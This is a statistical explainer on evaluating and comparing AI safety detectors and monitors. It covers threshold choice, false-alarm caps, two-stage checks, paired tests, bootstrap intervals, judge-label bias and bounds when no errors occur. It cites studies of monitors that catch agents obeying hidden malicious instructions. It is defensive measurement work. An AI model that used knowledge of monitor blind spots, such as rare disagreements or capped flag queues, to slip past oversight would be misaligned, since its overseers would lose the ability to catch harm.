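Treating all misses as equally harmful, and all false alarms as equally harmful, also ignores large differences between cases. A miss may be a rude joke or help with a weapon, and the harm from false alarms varies widely too. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm partly solves this problem. The measured rates are also uncertain. If B's real advantage in hit rate were 3 percentage points instead of 7, each extra catch would come with 1,332 more false alarms.

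### The price that J implies

Because J is simply the difference between the two rates, it is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. That is also the cheapest threshold only if the right-hand side of the inequality equals 1, which means

C_miss / C_alarm = (1 − π) / π

At a prevalence of 0.1%, maximising J treats one missed case as being as bad as 999 false alarms. With that weighting, A's errors on the million conversations are equivalent to 169,830 false alarms and B's to 139,860, so B is better, as its higher J suggests. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are 34,980 for A and 67,940 for B, so A is better.

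The weight J gives a miss relative to a false accusation also changes with prevalence. If harmful conversations became ten times rarer, one miss would come to count as much as 9,999 false accusations, although it would do no more damage than before. Smits gives the example of an oncologist who tests men and women for lung cancer. The disease is more common in men, so J would give less weight to missing it in a man, but the oncologist would be unlikely to care less about that miss.

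Maximising J sets a loose threshold, flagging every conversation whose score makes it more likely than average to be harmful. By the likelihood-ratio rule, a score at a slope of 1 is equally common among harmful and harmless cases, so it leaves the probability of harm at the average. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the flagged conversations would include one with a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

J gives equal weight to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In the million conversations, one percentage point of hit rate is 10 harmful conversations, while one point of false-alarm rate is 9,990 harmless ones. J gives equal weight to each false positive and each false negative only when half the cases are positive. Medical papers often describe J differently. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* states that it gives equal weight to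 false positives and false negatives, and that this rarely suits real clinical needs. According to Smits, Youden made the same claim about equal weight in 1950.

De Paula and colleagues tested their method on antibody measurements for SARS-CoV-2. When the two kinds of error had unequal costs, the threshold that accounted for costs and prevalence reduced the estimated cost of errors by up to 63% compared with the threshold that maximised J.

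J's equal weighting is defensible when the number of false alarms it treats as equivalent to one miss is close to the number that would actually do as much harm. Smits accepts it for screening a population in which a disease is rare, if a positive result only sends the person to a doctor. The same reasoning applies to a safety detector if a flag only triggers an automatic check that uses few resources. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* cites a related condition from the statistician Pepe, that errors in people without the disease do about as much harm as errors in people with it. This matches Smits's result if it refers to the total harm in each group. For requests for help with a biological weapon, one miss may do more harm than even 999 false accusations. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* describes the choice of which error matters more as a clinical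 decision, not a statistical one. Using J by default makes that choice depend on the prevalence.

### Capping the false-alarm rate

A company can set the highest false-alarm rate it will accept and choose the threshold with the highest hit rate within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, and *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) recommends it when one type of error has priority over the other. The company doesn't need to know the prevalence, which it usually doesn't, or agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. It can also promise harmless users a limit on false alarms that won't loosen whenever the company becomes more worried about misuse.

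The cap on false alarms can change which detector is best. Under a cap of 2%, A could stay as it is, but B would need a higher threshold, which might leave its hit rate above or below A's 85%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that safety classifiers tended to be more accurate when they reasoned before answering. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one classifier caught 40.0% of harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

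A cap on false alarms also implies a limit on how many are acceptable for each additional harmful answer caught, even if nobody states it. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a language model's internal activity as it answers, with a threshold chosen to keep the share of safe answers flagged under a cap. With the model Qwen3-8B, raising the cap from 5% to 10% increased the share of harmful answers caught from 76.6% to 89.8% on the data used to set the threshold. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the higher cap would add about 390 false alarms for each additional harmful answer caught. A company that chose the 5% cap would in effect be judging that to be too many.

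The main weakness of a cap is that it doesn't limit the miss rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that this rate can be large, and proposes leaving some cases undecided so that both error rates stay low among the rest. This helps only if a person or another system can handle the undecided cases.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that if a developer tunes the threshold until the false-alarm rate on test data equals the cap, the true rate in use may well be higher. Classifier A flagged exactly 2% of harmless conversations in testing, 20 of 1,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the company would have to set the threshold so that A flagged no more than 12 of them, and it would lose some hits.

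Even that margin protects only against chance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a flag on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm. Gao used 100 cases to set thresholds for a 10% cap, with the same kind of safety margin. On 75 new cases, the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. Chance would produce a result as bad as 18.7% about once in 600 tests, so the new cases evidently differed from the original 100.

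A cap on the average can also leave one group with most of the false alarms. At the 5% cap, a text-based monitor in Gao's study flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. Those figures are based on only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks. A company could set a cap for each group, but it would need enough harmless cases from every group to check that cap.

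### Capping the number of flags

The best reason for capping the number of flags is that reviewers can read only so many conversations, and unread flags protect no one. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 of every million conversations, but detector A flags 20,830 and detector B flags 60,860. If they read 5,000 at random from either queue, they will find about 204 harmful conversations in A's and only 76 in B's, even though B has the higher hit rate.

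The company would do better to raise the threshold until only 5,000 flags remain, or to have reviewers start with the highest scores. With harm this rare, 5,000 flags must include at least 4,000 false alarms, so the cap amounts to a false-alarm rate of 0.4% to 0.5%. But if the number of conversations doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, that rate has to fall by about half. A wave of attacks would also fill the queue and force the threshold up just when the company most needs to catch harm, and attackers could cause this on purpose.

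The threshold also affects whether operators trust the alarms. Axelsson cites studies of people who monitor power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, though he notes that nobody had tested this in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

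### When a flag leads to a second check

A false alarm does much less harm if the flag only sends the case for a more accurate check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier instead of refusing them. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, and about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. Few users would have tolerated a system that refused every exchange it flagged at that rate.

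*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds. A cheap probe decides the cases with clearly low or high scores, and a more expensive language model decides the cases in between. The gap between the thresholds determines how often the company pays for the language model.

A second check changes the price of a first-stage false alarm from C_alarm to

c + f·C_alarm

where c is the cost of the check and f is the share of the first stage's false alarms that the second stage upholds. Suppose that a check costs a hundredth of a false accusation, and that the second stage upholds 5% of false alarms and 90% of hits. These shares are close to what Anthropic's figures imply for auto mode. A first-stage false alarm then costs 0.06 of a false accusation. If the second stage works equally well on both detectors' flags, B becomes the better first stage once a miss is as bad as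 about 38 false accusations, compared with 571 when every flag is final.

Appeals similarly reduce the damage from a false alarm, but the user stays blocked until someone reverses the decision, and some users never appeal. Appeals also can't catch harmful cases that the detector missed.

It is tempting to multiply the error rates of the two stages. If A and a second detector each flag 2% of harmless conversations, independent errors would give a combined rate of 0.04%. But the same conversations tend to confuse both detectors. Return to the example in which A flags 1% of everyday conversations and 11% of toxicologists' questions, and toxicologists ask a tenth of the harmless questions. If the second detector has the same rates, and its errors are independent of A's within each group, the combined rate is

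0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.13%

That is more than three times the rate that simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of these false alarms fall on toxicologists. The same problem affects misses, because a disguise that gets past one detector may also get past the other. The second stage's error rates therefore have to come from cases that the first stage flagged.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows how much a second stage's performance can depend on the first. In simulated computer networks, Google's Gemini models reviewed alerts from earlier detection stages. In one group of systems, this review reduced the share of attacks detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%, because the models dismissed real attacks. When a different first stage passed on fewer false alarms and more evidence about each attack, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day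 and kept all 25 attacks that the first stage found.

### False alarms over repeated use

False alarms add up over a user's conversations, as they do over the actions in an agent's session. If each harmless conversation has a probability p of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a user with 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. At A's rate of 2%, the chance exceeds 50% after 35 conversations, and at B's rate of 6%, after 12. To keep that chance to 5% over 1,000 conversations, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 19,500.

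One user's conversations are rarely independent, since people return to the same subjects and write in the same style. Gao notes that without independence, the formula's inputs establish only that the chance of at least one false flag lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. For 1,000 conversations at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, that range is 0.1% to 100%. Suppose 1% of users work on subjects that trigger a false flag in one conversation out of ten, and the other 99% never trigger one. The average rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 conversations each, almost every user in the small group has had about 100 false flags and nobody else has had any.

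This matters most if penalties depend on the number of flags. If flags were independent, a rule that suspends accounts after three flags would suspend about 8% of harmless users with 1,000 conversations. In the clustered example it would suspend only 1%, but nearly all of them would be people whose work involves sensitive subjects, and most would reach three flags within their first 30 conversations.

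## Comparing two detectors on the same cases

Detector A's hit rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of 79.4% to 89.3%, and detector B's is 92%, with an interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. Both detectors classified the same 200 harmful conversations, so the overlap between the intervals is not enough to conclude that chance could explain the 7-point gap. Each interval allows for random variation in the test set as if the two detectors had been tested on different sets. If the shared set happened to contain many well-disguised attacks, both hit rates would fall, but the gap between them would change much less than either rate.

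Separate intervals also ignore the conversations on which the verdicts differ. These are the only ones that show which detector is better.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 165 | 15 |
| Only A flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only B flags | 19 | 45 |
| Neither flags | 11 | 935 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 |

A and B agree on 176 harmful conversations and 950 harmless ones. These conversations don't affect the difference between the detectors' rates because they count equally toward both. B's hit rate is higher by (19 − 5)/200, or 7 points, and its false-alarm rate is higher by (45 − 5)/1,000, or 4 points.

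### McNemar's test

In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed a test that uses only the disagreements. If A and B were equally good at catching harm, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour one as the other. On the harmful conversations there are 24 disagreements, and 5 of them favour A. The probability of 5 or fewer heads in 24 tosses is

(1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 + 42,504) / 2²⁴ = 0.0033

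Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in A's favour, gives a p-value of 0.0066. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference. A test that treated the hit rates as coming from separate sets of cases would give about 0.03. For the false alarms, which split 5 to 45, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 4 in a billion.

These results depend on which conversations each detector caught, as well as on the totals. If B had caught everything that A caught and 14 more, the hit rates would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.0001. If A had caught 16 conversations that B missed, and B had caught 30 that A missed, the p-value would be 0.054. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if testers publish only the two hit rates.

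The exact test used above is more conservative than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often five tests would wrongly show a difference in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test did so only 2.0% of the time on average, so it also misses many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. Its error rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario. In one of their examples, 7 of 21 children changed in one direction and 1 in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with the mid-p version. For A and B's hit rates, the mid-p value is 0.004, so the choice of version makes no practical difference.

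Harmful and harmless conversations need separate tests. A test of overall accuracy would compare the 50 conversations that only A classified correctly with the 24 that only B did, giving a p-value of 0.003 in A's favour. That result depends on the test set having five harmless conversations for every harmful one. But running two tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. *Compbdt*, which describes a program for comparing two medical tests on the same patients, cites simulations in which the best choice between separate and joint tests of the two rates depended on the prevalence and the sample size.

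Researchers sometimes use both paired and independent-samples methods in one paper. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, scored 2,250 dialogues by a strict text match and again by a language-model judge. The judge passed 949 dialogues that the strict match failed, and failed 67 that the strict match passed. The paper compares the two with McNemar's test, explaining that a test for independent samples would be wrong. Yet it uses a method for independent samples to compare its tutoring conditions, although each condition apparently used the same five models and 106 scenarios. The resulting intervals are probably wider than necessary.

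### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not show how large a difference might be. To get an interval, score each conversation 1 if only B flags it, −1 if only A does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the difference between the two rates. With b conversations flagged only by B, c flagged only by A, and n in total, the variance of that average is

[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n²

For the harmful conversations, this variance is (24 − 0.98)/40,000. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.4 points, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 2.4 = 4.7 points. The harmful and harmless sets contain different conversations, so the variance of the difference in J is the sum of the variances of the two differences.

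| | B minus A | Margin, paired | Margin if pairing is ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 7 points | ± 4.7 | ± 6.2 |
| False-alarm rate | 4 points | ± 1.4 | ± 1.7 |
| J | 3 points | ± 4.9 | ± 6.4 |

Pairing helps because A and B tend to catch and miss the same conversations. To get a margin of 4.7 points from separate test sets, the company would need about 350 harmful conversations for each detector, so it would have to label 700 instead of 200. Pairing would not narrow the margin if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated.

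### Why both rates differ and J does not

B clearly catches more harm than A and clearly raises more false alarms, but the interval for the difference in J runs from −1.9 to 7.9 points, which includes zero. B's hit rate is 7 points higher and its false-alarm rate is 4 points higher, so its J is only 3 points higher. The uncertainties in the two rates combine, making the margin for J slightly larger than the margin for the hit rate alone. The data show that B flags more readily than A, but not whether it is better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

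About 92% of the variance comes from the harmful conversations, so the interval would still include zero even with a million harmless ones. If the differences stayed the same, the company would need about 620 harmful conversations for the interval to exclude zero.

The same calculation works for any weight the company gives a miss relative to a false accusation. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detectors break even when one miss counts as much as 571 false accusations, but that figure depends on two estimated differences. For every weight between about 290 and 1,790, the interval for the difference in expected loss includes zero. A company that uses a weight of 50 can still choose A with confidence, and one that uses 5,000 can choose B, but at 400 the test doesn't show which detector has the lower expected loss.

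The J values of Meta's second pair of judges differed by 2.5 points. Even without the joint table, the paired formula shows that the margin of error would be smallest if all 40 of the stricter judge's hits were among the looser judge's 50. That margin would be 3.2 points, so the data cannot show that the looser judge has the higher J.

### When disagreements are few

The intervals above are Wald intervals, which rely on a normal approximation. They become unreliable when the test set is small or the detectors rarely disagree. Suppose that a new version of A catches one harmful conversation that A missed and misses none that A caught, so that it has 171 hits to A's 170. The Wald interval for the difference in hit rate runs from −0.5 to 1.5 points, which is remarkably precise given that the versions disagree on only one conversation. If they never disagreed, the interval would have zero width.

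*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) gives the formulas for the main alternatives. Newcombe's 1998 method starts with a Wilson interval for each detector's rate. It then combines the distances from each rate to its limits, adjusting for the correlation between the two detectors' verdicts. Because Wilson intervals are lopsided near 0% and 100%, the interval for the difference can be lopsided too.

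Tango's method, also from 1998, tries possible values of the true difference. For each value, it calculates how much the measured difference would vary if that value were correct, and it keeps the values that are consistent with the data. The Wald interval uses a single estimate of the variation, based on the observed disagreements, so it is too narrow when there are hardly any. When the value tried is zero, Tango's calculation is the same as the large-sample version of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test finds a significant difference at the corresponding level.

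Bonett and Price proposed a simpler repair, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the Wald formula.

| Method | B against A (19 to 5) | New version of A (1 to 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 2.3 to 11.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Bonett–Price | 2.1 to 11.8 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Newcombe | 2.3 to 12.1 | −1.1 to 2.2 |
| Tango | 2.4 to 12.2 | −1.4 to 2.8 |

With 24 disagreements the four methods nearly agree. With one, Tango's interval is twice as wide as the Wald interval.

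Statisticians do not agree on a single replacement for the Wald interval. According to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango recommended his own method for large differences and Newcombe's for small ones. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) cites several studies in which the Wald interval contained the true difference too rarely, and adopts Bonett and Price's correction. Erdoğan and Gülhan describe a simulation study by Wenzel and Zapf that recommended the Wald interval alongside Tango's. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tried different sample sizes and correlations. For safety classifiers, harmful cases are scarce and two versions of a detector may disagree on only a few, so there is little reason to risk the Wald interval when the alternatives need no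 more data.

### Resampling cases and families

The paired bootstrap replaces the formulas with repeated sampling from the test set. For A and B, a computer draws 200 conversations at random from the 200 harmful ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the 1,000 harmless ones. For each conversation drawn, it uses both detectors' verdicts. It then calculates the difference in J on the new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which for A and B should be close to the one from the formula.

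Drawing one set of cases for A and another for B would break the pairing and bring the margin back to about 6.4 points. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* describes the correct procedure for two medical-image classifiers. The researchers drew a shared set of patients 50,000 times and recalculated both models' scores each time. The method also works for scores with no convenient variance formula, such as F1.

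But resampling cannot make up for missing data, however many times it is repeated. In the example with one disagreement, no resampled set can contain a conversation that only the old version caught, so the interval would run from 0 to 1.5 points, as if the new version could not be worse. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested such methods in simulations of small AI evaluations. For paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap intervals contained the true difference as often as it should, even with 100 cases. Bonett and Price's method did better, and Arawjo advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 cases. For hit rates, only harmful cases count toward that 100, and many safety tests have fewer than 100 of them, even with thousands of harmless cases.

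The formulas, McNemar's test and the simple bootstrap all assume the cases are independent. Test builders often break this assumption by writing several versions of the same attack. Suppose the 200 harmful conversations used to compare A and B were 40 attacks, each written in five versions, and each detector nearly always gave all five versions the same verdict. The 19 disagreements in B's favour would then come from about four attacks, and the 5 in A's favour from about one. A split of 4 against 1 has a p-value of 0.375, compared with 0.0066 when every conversation is counted separately.

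Real families are rarely so uniform. If each family has m cases, and the scores of 1, 0 and −1 within a family have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)r

With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin for the hit rate grows from 4.7 to 8.1 points, so B's 7-point advantage would no longer be clear.

The remedy is to resample whole families, keeping every case in each family drawn. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, which tested eight language models as monitors of other models' reasoning. Three models had each answered 79 physics questions, giving 237 written solutions. Solutions to the same question share its difficulty, so the researchers resampled questions and took all three solutions each time. They also compared each monitor's performance on the same solutions with and without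 access to the correct answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, access to the answer changed the monitors' average hit rate by −8.3 points, with an interval of −19.6 to 3.0. Yeadon and colleagues point out that they did not resample the eight monitors, so the interval can't be used to predict how a ninth would behave.

A family can also include harmless cases. If each harmful case has a matched harmless version, the pair has to stay together in every draw, and the variances of the two differences no longer simply add.

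### A comparison with 21 false alarms

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, show how quickly the number of cases available for a comparison shrinks. They tested a web-security scanner on 200 cases, 87 with a real vulnerability and 113 without. The scanner raised 91 alarms, 70 correct and 21 false. A language model then checked each alarm and dismissed those it classified as false. It kept 48 of the 70 correct alarms with a basic prompt and 54 with a more detailed one. With each prompt, it dismissed 10 of the 21 false alarms.

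The paper's abstract reports a rise in the hit rate from 55.2% to 62.1%. On the 91 alarms, the new prompt was right and the old one wrong 13 times, and the reverse happened 7 times. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.26, and the mid-p version would give 0.19. A new prompt that was only as good as the old one could easily have produced this result. The paper's section on statistical tests describes the evidence as only directional.

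The model dismissed 47.6% of the false alarms (10 of 21), with a published interval of 19% to 76%. A Wilson interval would be narrower, at 28% to 68%, but would still be compatible with a filter that removes fewer than a third of false alarms or one that removes two-thirds. Sun and colleagues estimate that they would need about 200 false alarms to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement.

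The false alarms were not independent either. They fell into only about five of the groups in which the scanner reports its alarms, so resampling whole groups would leave only about five units to draw from. The model dismissed 10 of the 12 false alarms about SQL injection, an attack on a website's database, and none of the other nine. The result could therefore be very different on a site with a different mix of vulnerabilities. Three repeat runs gave almost identical scores, but they show only that the model answers consistently, because they add no new cases.

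A test set can therefore have 200 cases and still be far too small to answer a particular question. The 21 false alarms mattered here because the second stage receives only what the first stage flags. If a company tested a second check on A's flags, 1,000 harmless conversations would give it only 20 false alarms to test it on.

### When a model supplies the labels

All these methods assume the labels are correct. In large tests, a judge model often decides which cases are harmful, and its mistakes can make one of two equally good detectors look better. Suppose a judge labels every conversation correctly except for ten harmless ones that only B flags, which it labels harmful. This could happen if B and the judge were built on the same model. Those ten false alarms would count as hits, and B's advantage in J would rise from 3 points to 8.4, with an interval of 3.0 to 13.8, which excludes zero.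 Yet the judge would be right on 99% of the conversations, and its Cohen's kappa with the true labels would be 0.97.

Arawjo studied this problem and built evalstats, an open-source package, to address it. In simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences that did not exist. For yes-or-no labels, this happened in about 37% of tests, rather than the intended 5%, even with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. For ratings on a scale, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90.

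The size of these figures depends on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate. When the simulated judge made random errors without bias, the rate stayed at 5%. The problem is errors that favour one side of a comparison, and an overall agreement score cannot show whether errors do this. A larger test set does not help, because it narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

Arawjo's example with real data is more persuasive. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their averaged grades had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human grades on a random sample. On a standard test, the models' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human grades for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated the essays on one topic.

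The package corrects for this with prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the cases, and the software estimates the judge's average error on each side of the comparison, subtracts that error, and widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the estimate. On the essays, with 30 human grades per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random samples, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

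A good judge still saves some labelling. With N_lab human labels among N cases, and a correlation of ρ between human and judge labels, the corrected result is about as precise as one from

N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

human labels alone. If people label 100 of 1,000 cases and ρ² is 0.4, the judge makes those 100 labels worth about 156. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2.

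When two detectors share a test set, people can often save work by checking only the labels of cases on which the detectors disagree. A wrong label on a case where A and B agree barely affects the difference between them, since it changes only the totals. People could check the 74 conversations with disagreements and keep the judge's labels for the other 1,126. In the example above, they would find all ten wrong labels. They should not know which detector flagged each conversation, or they may favour one without meaning to.

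### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

A and B have different false-alarm rates, so the comparison of their hit rates partly reflects where their developers set the thresholds. If both had the same 2% cap on false alarms, their hit rates would show which detector catches more harm.

Developers should set the thresholds on data separate from the test set. A threshold chosen to give the best result on the test set will partly fit chance features of that set, and the detector with more settings to adjust will usually benefit more. Arawjo gives the same advice for judges, and counts even informal adjustments as tuning, such as changing a judge's prompt after reading its mistakes.

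Separate data do not make the threshold exact. B's true false-alarm rate may be above or below the 2% measured on the tuning conversations, and its hit rate will be too high or too low as a result. For a detector with h harmful test cases and a threshold set on b harmless ones, the variance of the hit rate at a given false-alarm rate is approximately

TPR(1 − TPR)/h + s²·FPR(1 − FPR)/b

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. Suppose that a detector has a hit rate of 85% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and that each extra point of false alarms there would bring 5 more points of hits. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the margin for the hit rate is 4.9 points if the threshold is treated as exact and 6.6 points if it is not. The problem is worse at strict limits, where the curve is steeper and the threshold depends on very few cases. With 1,000 harmless conversations,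 a limit of 0.1% allows just one false alarm.

The bootstrap can include this uncertainty if it repeats the tuning as well as the test. Each round draws a new set of tuning conversations, resets both thresholds to give 2% false alarms on that set, draws a new set of test conversations, and calculates the difference in hit rate. Both detectors must use the same draws, and families must stay together. The resulting interval applies to the claim that one detector is better than the other at a false-alarm rate of 2%. A company that has already fixed both thresholds and only wants to compare those two systems can skip the tuning and compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates at those thresholds.

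Sun and colleagues used a matched comparison to argue that checking alarms one at a time is better than checking them in groups. On 87 vulnerable cases and 113 harmless ones, the best group method had 45 hits and 12 false alarms, and the individual method had 48 hits and 11 false alarms. They conclude that a looser threshold cannot explain the advantage. The individual method did do better on both rates, but only by three hits and one false alarm.

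## What can be claimed when no errors are observed

If the company raises A's threshold far enough, A will flag none of the 1,000 harmless conversations. Suppose A still catches 140 of the 200 harmful ones, a hit rate of 70%. Its measured false-alarm rate is now zero, but its true rate is probably higher, because a sample of 1,000 can easily miss the rare conversations that would trigger a false alarm.

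The usual confidence interval cannot show this. It extends from the measured rate, p̂, by a margin of

1.96·√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

in each direction. If p̂ is 0, the margin is 0 too, whether the test had 10 cases or 10 million. The same happens when a detector catches every harmful case, because 1 − p̂ is then 0. Resampling the cases doesn't help either.

### Deriving the rule of three

A more useful question is how high the true rate could be before a result of zero became surprising. If each harmless case has a probability p of a false alarm and the cases are independent, the probability of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

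(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For A, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. Without the approximation, the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact bound. For 1,000 cases, the rule gives 0.3% and the exact bound is 0.299%, so the difference hardly matters. For 30 cases, the figures are 10% and 9.5%, and for 10 cases they are 30% and 25.9%.

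*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) introduced the rule to doctors. In one example, none of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent for medical scans had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused one in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's risk, so the absence of reactions in 167 patients couldn't show that the new agent was as safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) repeated the advice for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

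The exact bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves the method's guarantee for bounding the error rate of a language-model judge. The upper bound is the highest error rate at which a count as low as the observed one has at least a 5% chance. If the true rate is above the bound, a count that low had less than a 5% chance of occurring. So whatever the true rate is, at most one test in 20 will give a bound that is too low. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that A's own rate is below 0.3%.

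*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that no other popular frequentist method leads to the rule. Wilson's method, for example, gives a one-sided upper bound of about 2.7/n rather than 3/n. A detector with that false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 6.7% of tests.

Testers can also use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. With zero events, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which is 0.37% for A. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version at 99% confidence, which raises the numerator to about 5.3. The one-sided version suits a tester who only wants to know how high the rate could be. A reader needs to know the type of interval and the confidence level, because the same clean result can give 3.0/n,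 3.7/n or 5.3/n.

The rule also applies to misses. If a detector catches all 200 harmful conversations in a test, its miss rate is at most 1.5%, so its hit rate is at least 98.5%. If the test has only 20 harmful conversations and the detector catches them all, its hit rate is at least 86%. Most tests include few harmful cases, so "no misses" tends to be a weaker claim than "no false alarms".

### A few errors in a larger test

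The same method works when a detector makes a few errors. The bound is then the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer.

| Errors observed in n cases | Approximate upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n |

A detector with three false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases has an upper bound of 0.26% on its false alarm rate, compared with 1.0% for a detector with none in 300. The evidence for a low rate is therefore stronger for the first detector, even though the second had no false alarms. A small test can also easily miss a detector's false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations has a 36% chance of flagging none of the first 50.

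### Bounds on J and on differences

When the measured false-alarm rate is zero, the measured J equals the hit rate, which is 0.70 for A at its new threshold. A cautious lower bound for J is the lowest plausible hit rate minus the highest plausible false-alarm rate, allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each. For A these rates are about 63% and 0.4%, which gives a lower bound of about 0.63. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the hit rate. A detector that made no errors on any of the 1,200 conversations would have a measured J of 1 and a lower bound of 0.978.

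A false-alarm rate of 0.3% would lower J by only 0.003, although it would mean almost 3,000 false accusations in a million conversations.

A similar bound applies when two detectors never disagree. The difference between their rates cannot be larger than the share of cases on which they disagree, and if they disagree on none of n cases, the upper bound on that share is 3/n. If a new version of A gives the same verdict as the old one on every conversation, their hit rates differ by no more than 1.5 points and their false-alarm rates by no more than 0.3 points. Tango's method gives a slightly wider limit of 1.9 points for the hit rates. A company that says an update changed nothing should publish these limits, because a rise of 0.3 points would quadruple a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

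### Planning a test for a low rate

The formula also shows how large a test must be. A company that observes no false alarms can certify a false-alarm rate below 0.1% only if 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05, which requires n to be at least 2,995. To certify a miss rate below 1%, it needs at least 299 harmful cases with no misses.

Tests of these sizes protect against certifying a bad detector, but they often fail a good one. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 2,995 harmless cases. Larger tests that permit some false alarms would pass such a detector more often.

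| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| About 4,740 | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| About 7,750 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| About 19,400 | 12 | 82% | Almost 100% |

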